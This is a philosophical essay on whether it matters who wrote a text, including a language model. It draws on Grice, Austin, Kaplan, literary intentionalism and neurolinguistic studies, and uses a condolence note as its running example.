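# Does it matter who wrote a text? Authorship, meaning and effort as a signal

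## What is being asked when someone asks who wrote a text?

Authorship is the relation between a text and whoever produced it. People ask about it for practical reasons, such as settling a copyright dispute or deciding whether to believe a report, and for personal ones, such as wanting to know whether the sender of a kind letter meant it. Philosophers of language disagree about how far the meaning of words depends on what the person using them intends. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask when a hearer may believe something because somebody said it. Economists ask when observers can learn about a sender from an action that requires the sender to give something up.

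All of these questions now often arise about text written by language models. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes in response to requests. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the request and what it has written so far, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training. A program first adjusts the model's internal numbers, over trillions of tokens, until the model's predictions come close to the way existing texts continue. It then adjusts the numbers further so that the model follows instructions.

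### One note, four copies

To keep the issues apart, suppose a woman whose father has just died receives a note: "I am sorry about your father. I still think of the day he taught me to sail." Imagine four identical copies of it. A friend whom the father really did teach to sail wrote the first. A paid assistant who never met the father wrote the second from a three-word brief, "condolences, father, sailing", and a language model wrote the third from the same brief. The friend sent each of these on without reading it. A program that prints random characters produced the fourth by chance. The fourth copy is included to show what is left when nobody meant anything by the words. Nobody will ever hold such a copy, because with twenty-six letters, a space and a full stop to choose from, the chance of printing the note on any one try is about one in 10^110.

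Whether it matters which copy the daughter has depends on the question being asked. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025; LLM stands for large language model) describes and rejects an argument that it doesn't matter. Suppose two people think in quite different ways and then publish identical texts. The argument is that a reader deals only with the text, so the thinking behind it can make no difference. In other words, the text screens off the thought. A screens off B when, once someone knows A, B adds no further evidence about a given question. The note raises at least four questions, and the text can screen off its origin for one of them but not for another.

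**What do the words mean?** Sentence meaning is what words mean by the conventions of the language, whoever uses them. Anyone who reads English can get the note's sentence meaning from any of the copies, including the random one. For this kind of meaning, "only the text matters" is very nearly true. The exception is that "I" and "your" refer to a writer and a reader, and without them the note makes no definite claim about anyone's father.

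The British philosopher Paul Grice distinguished sentence meaning from speaker's meaning, which is what a person intends to get across by uttering words on an occasion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, George says "You make a better door than a window". He means that you should move, though the sentence itself doesn't mean that. People can also mean something without using words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at you at night. She intends you to believe that your lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to have that recognition as part of your reason for believing it. On Grice's original account, she means something because she has these three intentions.

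The friend's own copy fits the pattern, and the friend may mean more by it than the sentences contain, perhaps "ring me if you want company". The random copy has a sentence meaning but no speaker's meaning. The assistant's and the model's copies are harder cases because it is unclear whose intentions should count.

**What speech act, if any, did someone perform?** A speech act is something a person does by saying words, such as asserting, promising or apologising. The same content can be used for different acts, so "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat. Words can also be produced without a speech act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a sleeper who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" but has promised nothing. In another example, someone testing a microphone in a windowless room says "It's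 raining" when it happens to be raining, which is true but not an assertion. The random copy of the note also contains words without a speech act.

The friend who writes the note offers condolences and also makes an assertion, the speech act of putting a claim forward as true and becoming answerable for it. If the daughter asks which summer that was, the friend owes her an answer. Insincerity would not undo either act. J. L. Austin, whose lectures made speech acts a topic in philosophy, distinguished misfires, in which no act is performed (a passer-by with no authority "names" a ship), from abuses, in which the act is performed but falls short of its standard (a speaker makes a promise with no intention of keeping it). A friend who feels nothing and writes the note has still offered condolences, though badly. But a speech act requires someone to perform it, so "only the text matters" is false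 of speech acts.

**What may the reader infer about the sender?** Part of the note is testimony, which means telling someone something so that they can believe it on the teller's word. The daughter may not have been at the sailing lesson. If she believes it happened, she is relying on the friend's word, so it matters to her whether the friend is honest and has a decent memory.

An example from Grice shows where testimony stops. Herod presents Salome with the severed head of John the Baptist. He wants her to believe that John is dead, and to see that he wants this, but he isn't telling her so, because she can see it for herself. A proof also lets people see for themselves. A mathematics teacher who proves a theorem in class wants her pupils to believe it because of the proof, not because she says so. One reader, commenting on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, illustrated the distinction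 with two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture (which holds that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1). The other is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam veterans. If a language model turned out to have produced both, the accounts would be worthless, but the number would be as good as before because anyone could still check it.

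A text T screens off its producer B for a hypothesis H when P(H | T, B) = P(H | T), that is, when learning who produced the text doesn't change the probability of H for someone who has already read it. The equation holds for "this number is a counterexample" once the reader has checked the number, but it fails for "my friend has been thinking about my father." Grice's *Meaning* (1957) also discusses a kind of meaning that involves no intention, as in "Those spots mean measles." The note is evidence about its sender in much the same way, as a symptom that is only as strong as its link to the cause. The daughter can infer from the friend's own copy that the friend sat down and recalled a particular day. She can infer much less from the assistant's copy or the model's, though still something, since the word "sailing" in the brief came from the friend. This is why TsviBT asks people who publish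 machine-written text to share the prompt instead. Several readers objected that useful text often comes out of a long exchange in which the person makes many corrections, so no single prompt contains everything the person contributed. That objection is fair for a long document but weak for a note produced from a three-word brief.

Other readers of the essay defended judging a text by its words. One wrote that caring about the thought process behind a text justifies ad hominem argument, the fallacy of judging a claim by the person who makes it. Another pointed out that most communication describes the world, and that what matters is how accurate the description is. Both are right about claims the reader can check without the author's help. But their arguments don't apply to a sentence like "I still think of the day he taught me to sail", which only its writer can check.

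**What is the note worth to the reader?** Answering the questions above does not settle this one. If the daughter never learns which copy she has, she will take the same comfort from it in every case, so that much of its worth does come from the text alone. But suppose she keeps the note for a year and then finds out that the assistant wrote it. Many people in her place would feel that they had lost something, even though the text was the same. Someone who thinks only the words matter can call this feeling a mistake. To show that it is one, they need an argument about what people ought to value, because the fact that the copies are identical does not settle that.

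### Who wrote it, and how

People who ask "Who wrote this?" are usually asking both which person or system produced the text and how it was produced, including the steps and the amount of work involved. The two vary independently, since the friend could copy the two sentences out of a book of model letters in half a minute, and the assistant could spend an evening on them.

In a public quarrel in December 2004, almost the only thing at issue was the process of producing a text. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, admitted that a machine had put his signature on letters of condolence to the families of soldiers killed in combat. He said he had used it to speed up his replies and promised to sign every letter himself from then on, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House Stands By Beleaguered Rumsfeld* (2004). There was no doubt about who the letters came from. Orr (2004),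 in *Donald Rumsfeld and the myths of war*, quotes his statement that he "wrote and approved" more than a thousand of them. The wording and the official act of condolence would have been the same if he had signed with a pen. The critics were drawing an inference about Rumsfeld himself. Senator Saxby Chambliss, a Republican, thought that using the machine showed "a little insensitivity" and had no bearing on Rumsfeld's leadership. Orr considered the signatures trivial beside the conduct of the war, but still included them at the bottom of a long list of complaints.

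### What the work of writing can do

Why should the process matter, if the sender and the words stay the same? Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, give three separate reasons. Their term "decoupling" covers any case in which someone obtains a text without the human activity that used to go into it, and they ask what that activity was doing there. (They also discuss how institutions may try to repair the damage.)

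A text can serve as *evidence* of something about the writer that a reader cannot observe directly. A student's essay shows what the student knows, and a carefully tailored email to a professor shows real interest in the professor's work. Often the evidence is a costly signal, an action that is informative because people who lack the trait would find it too hard or not worth the effort. Language models weaken such evidence by making the text easy for everybody to produce. Readers lose evidence as soon as models are available, even where nobody has used one, because they know that someone could have. This also affects a friend who really did spend the evening writing a note, since the reader may doubt that effort.

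Writing can also form the writer. Teachers assign essays largely because composing an argument teaches students to think, and a duty to give written reasons makes a judge deliberate. The friend writing to the daughter has to bring the father to mind and choose one day out of many. A writer who hands over the writing loses this benefit, and the loss can take years to show. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with writing about gratitude, treats finding one's own words as part of the activity and not just a means to the text. Some participants found that writing with the AI kept them going when they were stuck, while others found that its suggestions interrupted their thoughts or made the writing feel less genuine. *Procedural Collapse* (2026) suggests that a writer can safely hand over work that leaves their understanding unchanged, but not work that builds it. By that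 standard, a request that begins "Write an essay arguing that" hands over far too much, because it includes the argument, the evidence, the organisation and the sentences.

Finally, the process can be *part of what the text is*, so that two texts with the same words are different kinds of thing. In 2022, people who had paid $599 for a "hand-signed" book by Bob Dylan compared photographs and discovered that their signatures were identical. An autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature from a template, had made them. The publisher offered refunds, since the fans had wanted a book that Dylan had signed himself, not a perfect copy of his signature. Similarly, in law, the same wording makes a valid will only if someone produces it by the required procedure. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also borrow an account of achievement from the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who counts a difficult process and its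 product together as one thing, so that of two equally good books, the one that was harder to write is the greater achievement.

Evidence is easy to confuse with constitution (being part of what the thing is). We can tell them apart by asking whether the daughter would still prefer the friend's own writing if she knew of the friend's grief for certain from another source. If so, the writing was part of what she valued. If the assistant's copy would do just as well, she valued the writing as evidence. The US government faced a similar question in 2011, when President Obama, who was abroad, had an autopen sign a bill into law. A machine can do this if a signature only authenticates a decision, but not if signing is itself a step in making the law. The White House relied on a 2005 legal opinion, which held that a president may delegate the physical act of signing but not the decision.

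Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour describe an opposing view, which they call the output-oriented account, on which a practice is worth exactly what its product is worth and the process matters only so far as it improves the product. On this view, nothing is lost if a language model writes an equally satisfactory text. For many texts this is correct. Nobody cares whether the instructions on a medicine bottle were hard to write, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it. People have always written with tools, so it is also fair to ask anyone who claims a loss to explain why the old activity remains essential once an automated alternative exists. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour accept this requirement. They cite the philosopher Bernard Suits on mountaineering, where going up with ropes still counts as climbing but arriving by helicopter does not. Judging a given use of a model therefore requires deciding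 whether it is more like using ropes or taking a helicopter.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports interviews with professional writers who had preferred an excerpt and then learned that an AI had written it. Many of them no longer thought that polish separated human writing from machine writing, and pointed instead to effort, time pressure and repeated revision. This is only weak evidence against the output-oriented account, because the writers had chosen the AI's text on its merits and turned to the process after learning its source, when their own standing as writers was at stake.

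The condolence note is a harder case for the account. The daughter takes comfort partly from believing that the friend remembered her father and sat down to tell her so. A defender of the account can say that she wants comfort and that the best-phrased note will comfort her most. But a copy that works only while she is wrong about where it came from is not an equally satisfactory product, unless it doesn't matter that she is deceived.

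## Does the speaker change what the words say?

By definition, sentence meaning stays the same whoever utters the sentence. But it is seldom a complete claim, and hearers usually want to know more than what a sentence means. The speaker affects what a hearer takes from the words at several stages of interpretation.

### Words that depend on who is speaking

When John and Mary each say "I am hungry", John says that John is hungry and Mary says that Mary is. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on indexicals, which are words such as "I", "here" and "today" whose reference shifts with the occasion. The philosopher David Kaplan explained the shift by giving each of these words two kinds of meaning. The *character* of a word is the constant rule that competent speakers know, which for "I" is roughly "the person speaking or writing". The *content* is what the rule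 yields on an occasion, which for "I" is John when John speaks and Mary when Mary speaks. Character is therefore a function from contexts to contents, and "I am hungry" is true in a context exactly when the speaker is hungry at that time.

On Kaplan's view, the rule picks out a person but isn't part of the content, which is simply that person. A woman who says "I might have kept quiet" is saying something true about herself, not that there might have been a speaker who wasn't speaking. Huang (2025), in *Non-referential Uses of "I" and Its Perspectival Character*, disputes whether this always holds, arguing that when people use "I" to simulate something, its content depends on the perspective from which the speaker identifies herself.

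If the friend wrote the condolence note, "I" refers to the friend. If a language model wrote it, Kaplan's rule does not clearly settle what "I" refers to, because the model produced the words but the friend sent them. The note is false if "I" refers to the model, since nobody taught it to sail, but true if "I" refers to the friend, as long as the father did teach the friend and the friend still thinks of that day.

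The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indexicals* mentions a similar puzzle, the answering machine message "I am not here now". Anyone who says this aloud seems to say something false, because speakers are always where they are. But the recording makes sense to callers, because they take "now" to be the time of the call, not the time of the recording. So words can get their reference from a context other than the one in which somebody produced them. The daughter will likewise take "I" to be the person whose name is at the bottom of the note, as people have always done with letters that a secretary drafted, and this seems the better reading. On that reading, two friends who send her the same machine-written draft make different claims, and one can be true while the other is false.

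Some models distinguish their own messages from others internally. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) presented the same text to 25 models as the model's own message, as the user's, or as a system instruction. In 13 of the models, the internal representations set the model's own message apart. But this result concerns who said what within a conversation, so it doesn't settle whom the "I" of a letter refers to.

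### Which meaning and which person

Many words have more than one conventional meaning, and the speaker's background helps hearers choose between them. "I found his bonnet in the garage" is probably about part of a car if a British person wrote it, and about a hat if an American did. Cai, Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *Accent modulates access to word meaning*, asked British participants to respond to spoken words with whatever came to mind. They were more likely to think of the hat when they heard "bonnet" in an American accent than in a British one. In such cases, the speaker's background only affects which of the word's existing meanings hearers choose.

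Names leave more open, because nothing in "Sam was kind to me" determines which Sam it is about. On the philosopher Saul Kripke's influential account, a name refers to whoever is at the start of the chain of uses through which the speaker learned it. Two people who learned the name in different circles can therefore write the same sentence about different Sams. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, applies this account to language models and argues that their names refer because chains of use run back through the training text to the people its writers had in mind. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model belongs to those chains, but allows that the model's sentences can still be true or false, with a reference that comes from the intentions behind its design.

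### What the speaker leaves unsaid

Speakers also get things across without putting them into words. Grice called this implicature, and he explained it by assuming that people in conversation generally cooperate. He described what they expect of each other in four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
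- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Suppose the daughter gets a letter that says "Your father had repaid some of his creditors." Taken literally, the sentence would still be true if he had repaid them all. But if the family's solicitor wrote it, the daughter will conclude that some debts remain. The solicitor has been through the accounts, so she knows whether he repaid everyone. If he had, she would have written "all", because it is more informative and the daughter obviously wants to know.

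That inference depends on what the solicitor knows. If a neighbour wrote the same sentence after hearing of two repayments, the daughter should conclude only that the neighbour doesn't know about the rest. The sentence meaning is the same in both letters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, using another of Grice's examples, that a speaker can cancel an implication by adding that she doesn't mean it. The solicitor could write "some, and in fact all" without contradicting herself, which shows that "not all" isn't part of the meaning of "some".

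Irony relies on the same kind of reasoning. One person says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and another replies "You eat so healthily!" A listener who assumes that the second person understood the remark and knows what fried chicken is will conclude that the reply isn't sincere, while a listener who doubts that the second person understood will take it as a mistake. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *When AI companions become witty*, used this exchange and others like it in an experiment with Mandarin speakers, 59 of whom were included in the analysis. They told one group that two people were talking and the other that a person was talking to an AI companion, though the researchers had scripted every remark. When participants noticed that a reply didn't fit, those who thought it came from a person attributed the mismatch to irony about 75% of the time and to incomprehension about 16% of the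 time, compared with about 56% and 40% for those who thought it came from an AI. Whether readers took the same reply as a joke or an error therefore depended on what they assumed the speaker had understood.

### What it takes to mean something

Implicature is one form of speaker's meaning. In his 1957 paper, Grice tried to say what speaker's meaning is, and began by contrasting it with natural meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives "Smoke means fire" as an example of natural meaning. If smoke means fire, there is a fire, and it makes no sense to add "but nothing is burning". But three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has miscounted. The conductor meant something by the rings, or should have, whereas smoke can mean fire without anyone meaning anything by it.

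Grice reached his analysis by trying simpler ones and finding counterexamples. One was that to mean something is to do something in order to make another person believe it. But a murderer who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to believe that its owner did it, and the handkerchief doesn't mean that. The murderer has to hide his intention, so Grice added that the person must also intend the audience to recognise the intention. Herod meets that condition too when he openly presents Salome with the severed head of John the Baptist, but he isn't telling her that John is dead.

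Grice compared a photograph with a drawing to find what was still missing. If I show Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X, he will become suspicious whatever he thinks I intend, just as he would if I had left it in his room by accident. A drawing of the same scene will persuade him only if he thinks I am trying to inform him and not just doodling. So the driver who flashes her headlights must also intend you to believe her partly because you recognize her intention.

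Grice required that recognising the speaker's intention give the listener a reason to respond, because if merely causing the response were enough, too many things would count as meaning something. He imagined a man who blushes whenever he recognises that a certain grunt is meant to make him blush. Grice didn't think the grunt would mean anything, because the man can't control his blushing.

On this analysis, the sentences in the model's note keep their full meaning, but the friend who sent it unread may mean only part of it. The friend can intend the daughter to believe that the friend is sorry, and to believe it because she recognises that intention. But someone who hasn't read the note can hardly have such an intention about the particular claim "I still think of the day he taught me to sail."

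Grice did connect sentence meaning to speakers, but to speakers in general. As a first attempt, he suggested that what a sign means at any time comes down to what people intend to bring about by using it. If so, English speakers together gave "sorry" its meaning, and no single letter-writer can change it. (Whether words keep their meaning when nobody at all meant them is a separate dispute.)

### Who is entitled to do what

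When an umpire says "Out!" the batter has to leave the field. A spectator who shouts the same word has only expressed an opinion. Austin's conditions for a successful speech act explain the difference. There must be an accepted procedure in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances, with a certain effect. The people and circumstances must be right for the procedure, and the participants must carry it out correctly and completely. If any of this fails, the act misfires. Where the procedure calls for particular thoughts or feelings, the participants should also have them and behave accordingly afterwards. If they don't, the act is still performed, but it is an abuse. The spectator's shout fails because the spectator is the wrong person, even if it sounds exactly like the umpire's.

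Austin also thought that many acts need a hearer to take them in the right way. The philosopher Quill Kukla builds on this in *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (2014). Kukla argues that a woman can use the standard words for one act and, because of how her hearers respond, end up performing a different act, which gives her less power than the same words would have given a man. Kukla calls this discursive injustice. In one example, a woman manages a factory floor where nearly all the workers are men. She is entitled to give orders and phrases them as any manager would, but the men treat them as requests. Since people may decline a request and expect thanks for agreeing to one, the men feel free to choose whether to do what she says.

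One could object that she did give orders and the workers failed to recognise them. This is plausible as far as her official authority goes. If the company disciplined a worker for ignoring her, he could not easily defend himself by saying he thought she was asking a favour. But a manager gives orders to get things done without bargaining over each one, and she can't do that if the workers never respond to her words as orders. Kukla's account explains this loss better. On either account, the words keep their sentence meaning, and the speaker's position affects what she can do with them.

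### What happens in the brain

Van Berkum, van den Brink and colleagues (2008), in *The Neural Integration of Speaker and Message*, tested whether people work out what a sentence means before they consider the speaker. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp, which shows a negative wave called the N400 roughly 400 milliseconds after a word begins. The wave is larger when the word is harder to fit with what came before. Twenty-four Dutch speakers heard 160 test sentences mixed in with other sentences. Half of the test sentences were in a voice that suited the content and half were in one that didn't. In a mismatched sentence, a young child might say "Every evening I drink some wine before I go to sleep", or someone with an upper-class accent might say "I have a large tattoo on my back".

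The unsuitable voice enlarged the N400 by 0.66 microvolts at the back of the head. The difference appeared 200 to 300 milliseconds into the critical word, which lasted about half a second on average. Nonsense, such as "Dutch trains are sour and blue", enlarged the N400 by 2.71 microvolts, with the same distribution over the scalp. Van Berkum and colleagues concluded that one early process handles both the words and the speaker, and that "to the brain of the language user, there is no context-free meaning". They warned against reading much into the difference in size between the two effects, because the nonsense was always absurd, while most of the mismatched voices only went against a stereotype.

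The speaker's power may matter, as well as their age or class. In *Yes, You Can?*, Bornkessel-Schlesewsky, Krauspenhaar and Schlesewsky (2013) showed participants videos of the German finance minister, a media personality and an unknown speaker making true and false statements. The researchers found that participants' early brain responses depended on the speaker's ability to act on his words.

More recent experiments change only what readers believe about the source. In the irony study, Rao and colleagues also measured the P600, a later positive wave that they link to the effort of reinterpreting an apparent mistake as a joke. Irony raised it by 0.78 microvolts when participants thought a person was speaking and by 0.34 when they thought it was an AI. In *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies from an LLM versus human interlocutor*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2024) found a smaller N400 to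 nonsense such as "set the moon" (for "set the clock") when readers believed a language model had written it. Grammatical errors, however, produced a P600 only when readers attributed them to a model. This is probably because people expect models to write nonsense sometimes but to get their grammar right.

Chládková, Svoboda and Filip (2026), in *Who Wrote the Story?*, gave 38 Czech readers two human-written stories and told them that an AI had generated one. Words that made no sense again produced a smaller N400 in the supposedly AI-generated story. Filimonova, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *Does the brain similarly process information from an AI vs. a human*, had 29 people read true and false statements in Spanish, each preceded by an icon attributing it to a human or an AI. But here the N400 to false statements was much the same for both sources. Both studies are small, and the effect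 of an AI label may depend on the type of error or on how strongly readers have the source in mind.

The experiments are good evidence that listeners use what they know about a speaker very early, but much weaker evidence about what sentences mean. A child's sentence about wine is surprising because "wine" means the same thing when a child says it as when an adult does. If the word's meaning changed to suit the speaker, the sentence would not be surprising. Grice's distinction between what a sentence means and what a speaker means also doesn't require hearers to work out one before the other, so the timing counts against a theory of comprehension but not against the distinction. The test sentences also contained words such as "I" and "our", whose content does vary with the speaker. Van Berkum and colleagues included these words to make an effect more likely, though they predicted that it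 would also appear without them.

The studies with false labels are also limited because they test the effect of who readers believe wrote a text, not who actually wrote it. Chládková's readers responded differently to two stories that both had human authors, so even a false belief about the author can change how someone reads a text.

### Is the speaker just part of the context?

Someone who thinks that only the words matter can accept most of this and reply that the speaker is just one part of the context. "Today" depends on the date just as "I" depends on the speaker. The brain data also fit this reply. Van Berkum (2008) describes an experiment with a cartoon-like story about an amorous peanut, in which "the peanut is in love" produced a smaller N400 than "the peanut is salted". The story had changed what readers expected, though the speaker was the same.

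The reply is right that the speaker has no monopoly, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the text is enough. Someone who finds the condolence note in a second-hand book can read every word and still can't tell whose father died or who went sailing, because that takes context that isn't on the page.

The speaker can also have a different role from the rest of the context. For implicature, much of the context matters because it is evidence about the speaker. The date of the solicitor's letter and the question it answers help the daughter work out what the solicitor knew and was trying to convey. Without those clues, the daughter may misunderstand the letter, but what the solicitor meant by it stays the same.

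The reply works better for acts that depend on an official role. Any qualified umpire can give the batter out. But nobody can stand in for the friend, because whether "he taught me to sail" is true depends on who says it.

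## Can a text mean something if nobody meant it?

If the conventions of English are enough to give a sentence its meaning, the random copy of the condolence note means something. Some critics and philosophers deny this because they hold that marks nobody meant only look like words, and several have recently extended the argument to everything that language models write. The argument began before language models existed, among literary critics who disagreed about whether a poem means what its author had in mind.

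### Critics for and against the author

In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. They reasoned that if a poet succeeded, the poem shows what he was trying to do, and if he failed, the evidence lies outside the poem. As an example, they asked whether the line in T. S. Eliot's "Prufrock" about hearing the mermaids singing alludes to one by John Donne. A reader could consider whether the allusion would make sense in the poem, or could write to Eliot, who was still alive, and ask him. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought that Eliot's answer would have nothing to do with the poem.

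Beardsley later argued more directly that a text can mean something its author didn't intend. He cited a 1744 poem by Mark Akenside in which the creator raises his "plastic arm". Akenside meant an arm that gives things shape, but the phrase can now also mean a synthetic arm, which he can't have intended. Beardsley also cited a misprint about a man "filled with righteous indigestion", which readers understand although nobody meant it. The misprint is the better example, because someone who ties meaning to the author's intention can say that anyone who pictures a synthetic arm has misread Akenside.

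The French critic Roland Barthes went further in *The Death of the Author* (1967). He began with Balzac's description of a castrato disguised as a woman, which lists the sudden fears and whims of "woman herself". Barthes asked whether the speaker was the story's hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the novelist with theories about femininity, or the common wisdom of the time. He thought nobody could know, because writing cuts words off from the voice they came from. For Barthes, a text is a fabric of quotations from the surrounding culture, and it comes together only in the reader.

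Michel Foucault asked instead what people use authors for. In *What Is an Author?* (1969), he described an "author function", by which readers and institutions group texts under a name, expect them to agree with each other and hold somebody liable for them. He wrote that some texts, such as private letters, have a signatory but no author. The kinds of text that need a named author have also changed over time. Medieval readers wanted a name on a scientific text but accepted stories without one, and later readers did roughly the reverse. Foucault's account suggests why people look for a name to attach even to a text that no person composed, but it doesn't settle whether words that nobody meant can mean anything.

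The American critic E. D. Hirsch defended intentionalism, the view that a text means what its author intended, in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). He accepted that conventions limit what an author can mean by given words. But the words usually allow several readings, and Hirsch thought that no reading could be right or wrong without the author's intention. One of his examples was Wordsworth's *A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal*, in which a dead woman is "Rolled round in earth's diurnal course, / With rocks, and stones, and trees." One critic found this ending bleak because she is now as lifeless as a stone, while another found it consoling because she has joined the life of nature. Hirsch thought the consoling reading more probable because it fits what Wordsworth believed about nature when he wrote the poem.

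### The poem on the sand

Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels used the same poem in *Against Theory* (1982). Suppose you are walking along a beach and find the first stanza written in the sand. You understand it, perhaps without thinking about an author. Then a wave washes up and recedes, leaving the second stanza below the first.

Lisa Siraganian, who defends the argument in *Against Theory, now with bots!*, describes the two kinds of explanation that Knapp and Michaels think you now have. Either some agent, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, meant the marks, or a mechanical process such as erosion produced them. In the second case, they say, the marks "merely seem to resemble words". In their story, a small submarine then surfaces, and people in white lab coats climb out and cheer because their experiment has worked. You go back to thinking that the same marks are a poem, because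 you now believe somebody meant them.

Hirsch told critics to look for the author's intention, as if it were a separate thing that could guide them to the meaning. Knapp and Michaels made the stronger claim that meaning and intention are the same thing, which leaves critics no choice of method to argue about. They also argued that if language without intention is impossible, whether a computer can speak depends only on whether it can have intentions.

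The story does show that people treat marks differently depending on where they think the marks came from. Siraganian adds Stanley Fish's example of a rock that seems to have "help" carved into it. Once you decide that erosion made the marks, Fish says, you lose all interest in interpreting them. But you lose interest because nobody needs rescuing, and you can only be relieved about that because you read the word. The critic Toril Moi makes a similar reply to the wave poem. She says that we recognise the words at once, and asks how she could turn them back into mere marks. Siraganian answers that by reading them, Moi has already treated them as intended. Here Siraganian assumes what needs to be proved. A walker who is certain that the waves made the marks can still say whether the lines rhyme and translate them into French, and other English speakers can check the translation.

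A better argument for Knapp and Michaels's side is that the sand doesn't determine which conventions apply. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that infinitely many possible languages could use the same marks. Even within English, a word such as "bonnet" follows different conventions in different countries. They also imagine a speaker, Sita, who mistakes a sports bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is. They expect most people to judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determined which kind of bat the sentence was about.

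Someone who thinks conventions suffice can accept all this with one small concession, that the sand poem means less than Wordsworth's does. Read as English, the marks on the sand have whatever meanings English allows, and where it allows two, nothing determines which is meant. The sand poem is therefore neither the bleak poem nor the consoling one, and its "she" refers to no one.

Ordinary mistakes also count against the view that meaning depends only on intention. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe a doctor who texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm" when he meant to text his child. The nurse tests the patient and can fairly say that she followed the message. This example is weaker than it seems, because the doctor did mean something by the words, though he meant them for someone else. Their other example is harder for an intentionalist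 to explain. A person who tries to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" instead, and so say the word "bat" without intending to.

Yet Stone and Stojnić agree with Knapp and Michaels about the waves. On their account, a sound or mark counts as a particular word only if the process that produced it connects, through earlier uses, to the coining of that word. A slip of the tongue has this connection, because the speaker picked up "bat" from other speakers. Waves don't have it, but they argue that a language model does, because it learned its words from text that people wrote. On this view, the random copy of the note contains no words, while the model's copy is ordinary English, even if the model intended nothing.

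### Imagining an author

Hypothetical intentionalism, a middle view, holds that a text means what a suitable reader would take its author to intend, whether or not anyone intended it. In one version, the reader forms the best hypothesis about what the real author intended. In another, the reader imagines an author who has full command of the language and need never have existed.

*Texts Without Authors* tests both versions and four other theories on machine-written literature. It assumes that such a text has no author in the relevant sense, because the model has no intentions about it and the person who wrote the prompt neither composed it nor knew what it would contain.

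| Theory | What fixes the meaning | What happens when there is no author |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme actual intentionalism | The author's intention, even against convention | There is no intention to find |
| Modest actual intentionalism, first version | The author's intention where it fits the conventions, and otherwise nothing | The text is meaningless |
| Modest actual intentionalism, second version | The author's intention where it fits the conventions, and otherwise convention, if that settles it | The theory turns into conventionalism |
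| Conventionalism | The conventions of the language | The text has a meaning, but the theory misses what the work as a whole is about |
| Hypothetical intentionalism, actual author | An informed audience's best hypothesis about the real author's intention | There is nobody to form a hypothesis about |
| Hypothetical intentionalism, postulated author | An informed audience's best hypothesis about an ideal author's intention | The text has a meaning, including what the whole is about |

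The choice between the two remaining views depends on literary meaning, which can go beyond what the sentences literally mean. *Animal Farm* is literally a story about animals, but it is also a political allegory. *Texts Without Authors* gives two examples that it argues conventionalism can't handle. Caroline Bergvall's *Via* sets the opening of Dante's *Inferno* beside 47 English translations of it. No line in it mentions translation, but the work is about translation. Stephen Marche's *Death of an Author* is a detective novella about AI and literature, and part of its point is that Marche produced almost all of it with language models. An ideal author could have intended these effects, so readers can attribute them to one. Unlike Barthes's reader, the imagined author also rules out some readings, such as one of *Animal Farm* as an allegory of the 2016 American election.

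However, neither example is a clean case of a text that nobody meant. Bergvall chose the translations and set them side by side, and that arrangement makes *Via* a work about translation. Marche decided to use AI to make a book about AI. A theory based on real people's intentions explains both works at least as well. Some conventionalists let context count, and they can probably explain both works too. A fairer test would be a story that a model wrote from a bare request and that nobody selected or edited.

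The theory still describes how people read well. The daughter who gets the model's note will imagine a friend who remembers a day on the water, and will understand each sentence as something such a friend would say. This tells her what the note means, but it gives her no reason to think the friend exists.

### Whether a model's words refer

Most philosophers think that meaning also requires reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill as it crawls across sand. Putnam thought that the ant hadn't depicted Churchill, since it had never seen him and didn't intend to depict anything. For the same reasons, it wouldn't have referred to Churchill if it had traced the letters of his name. Putnam then considered a machine that could converse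 about apples but had no senses, and concluded that its word "apple" also failed to refer to apples.

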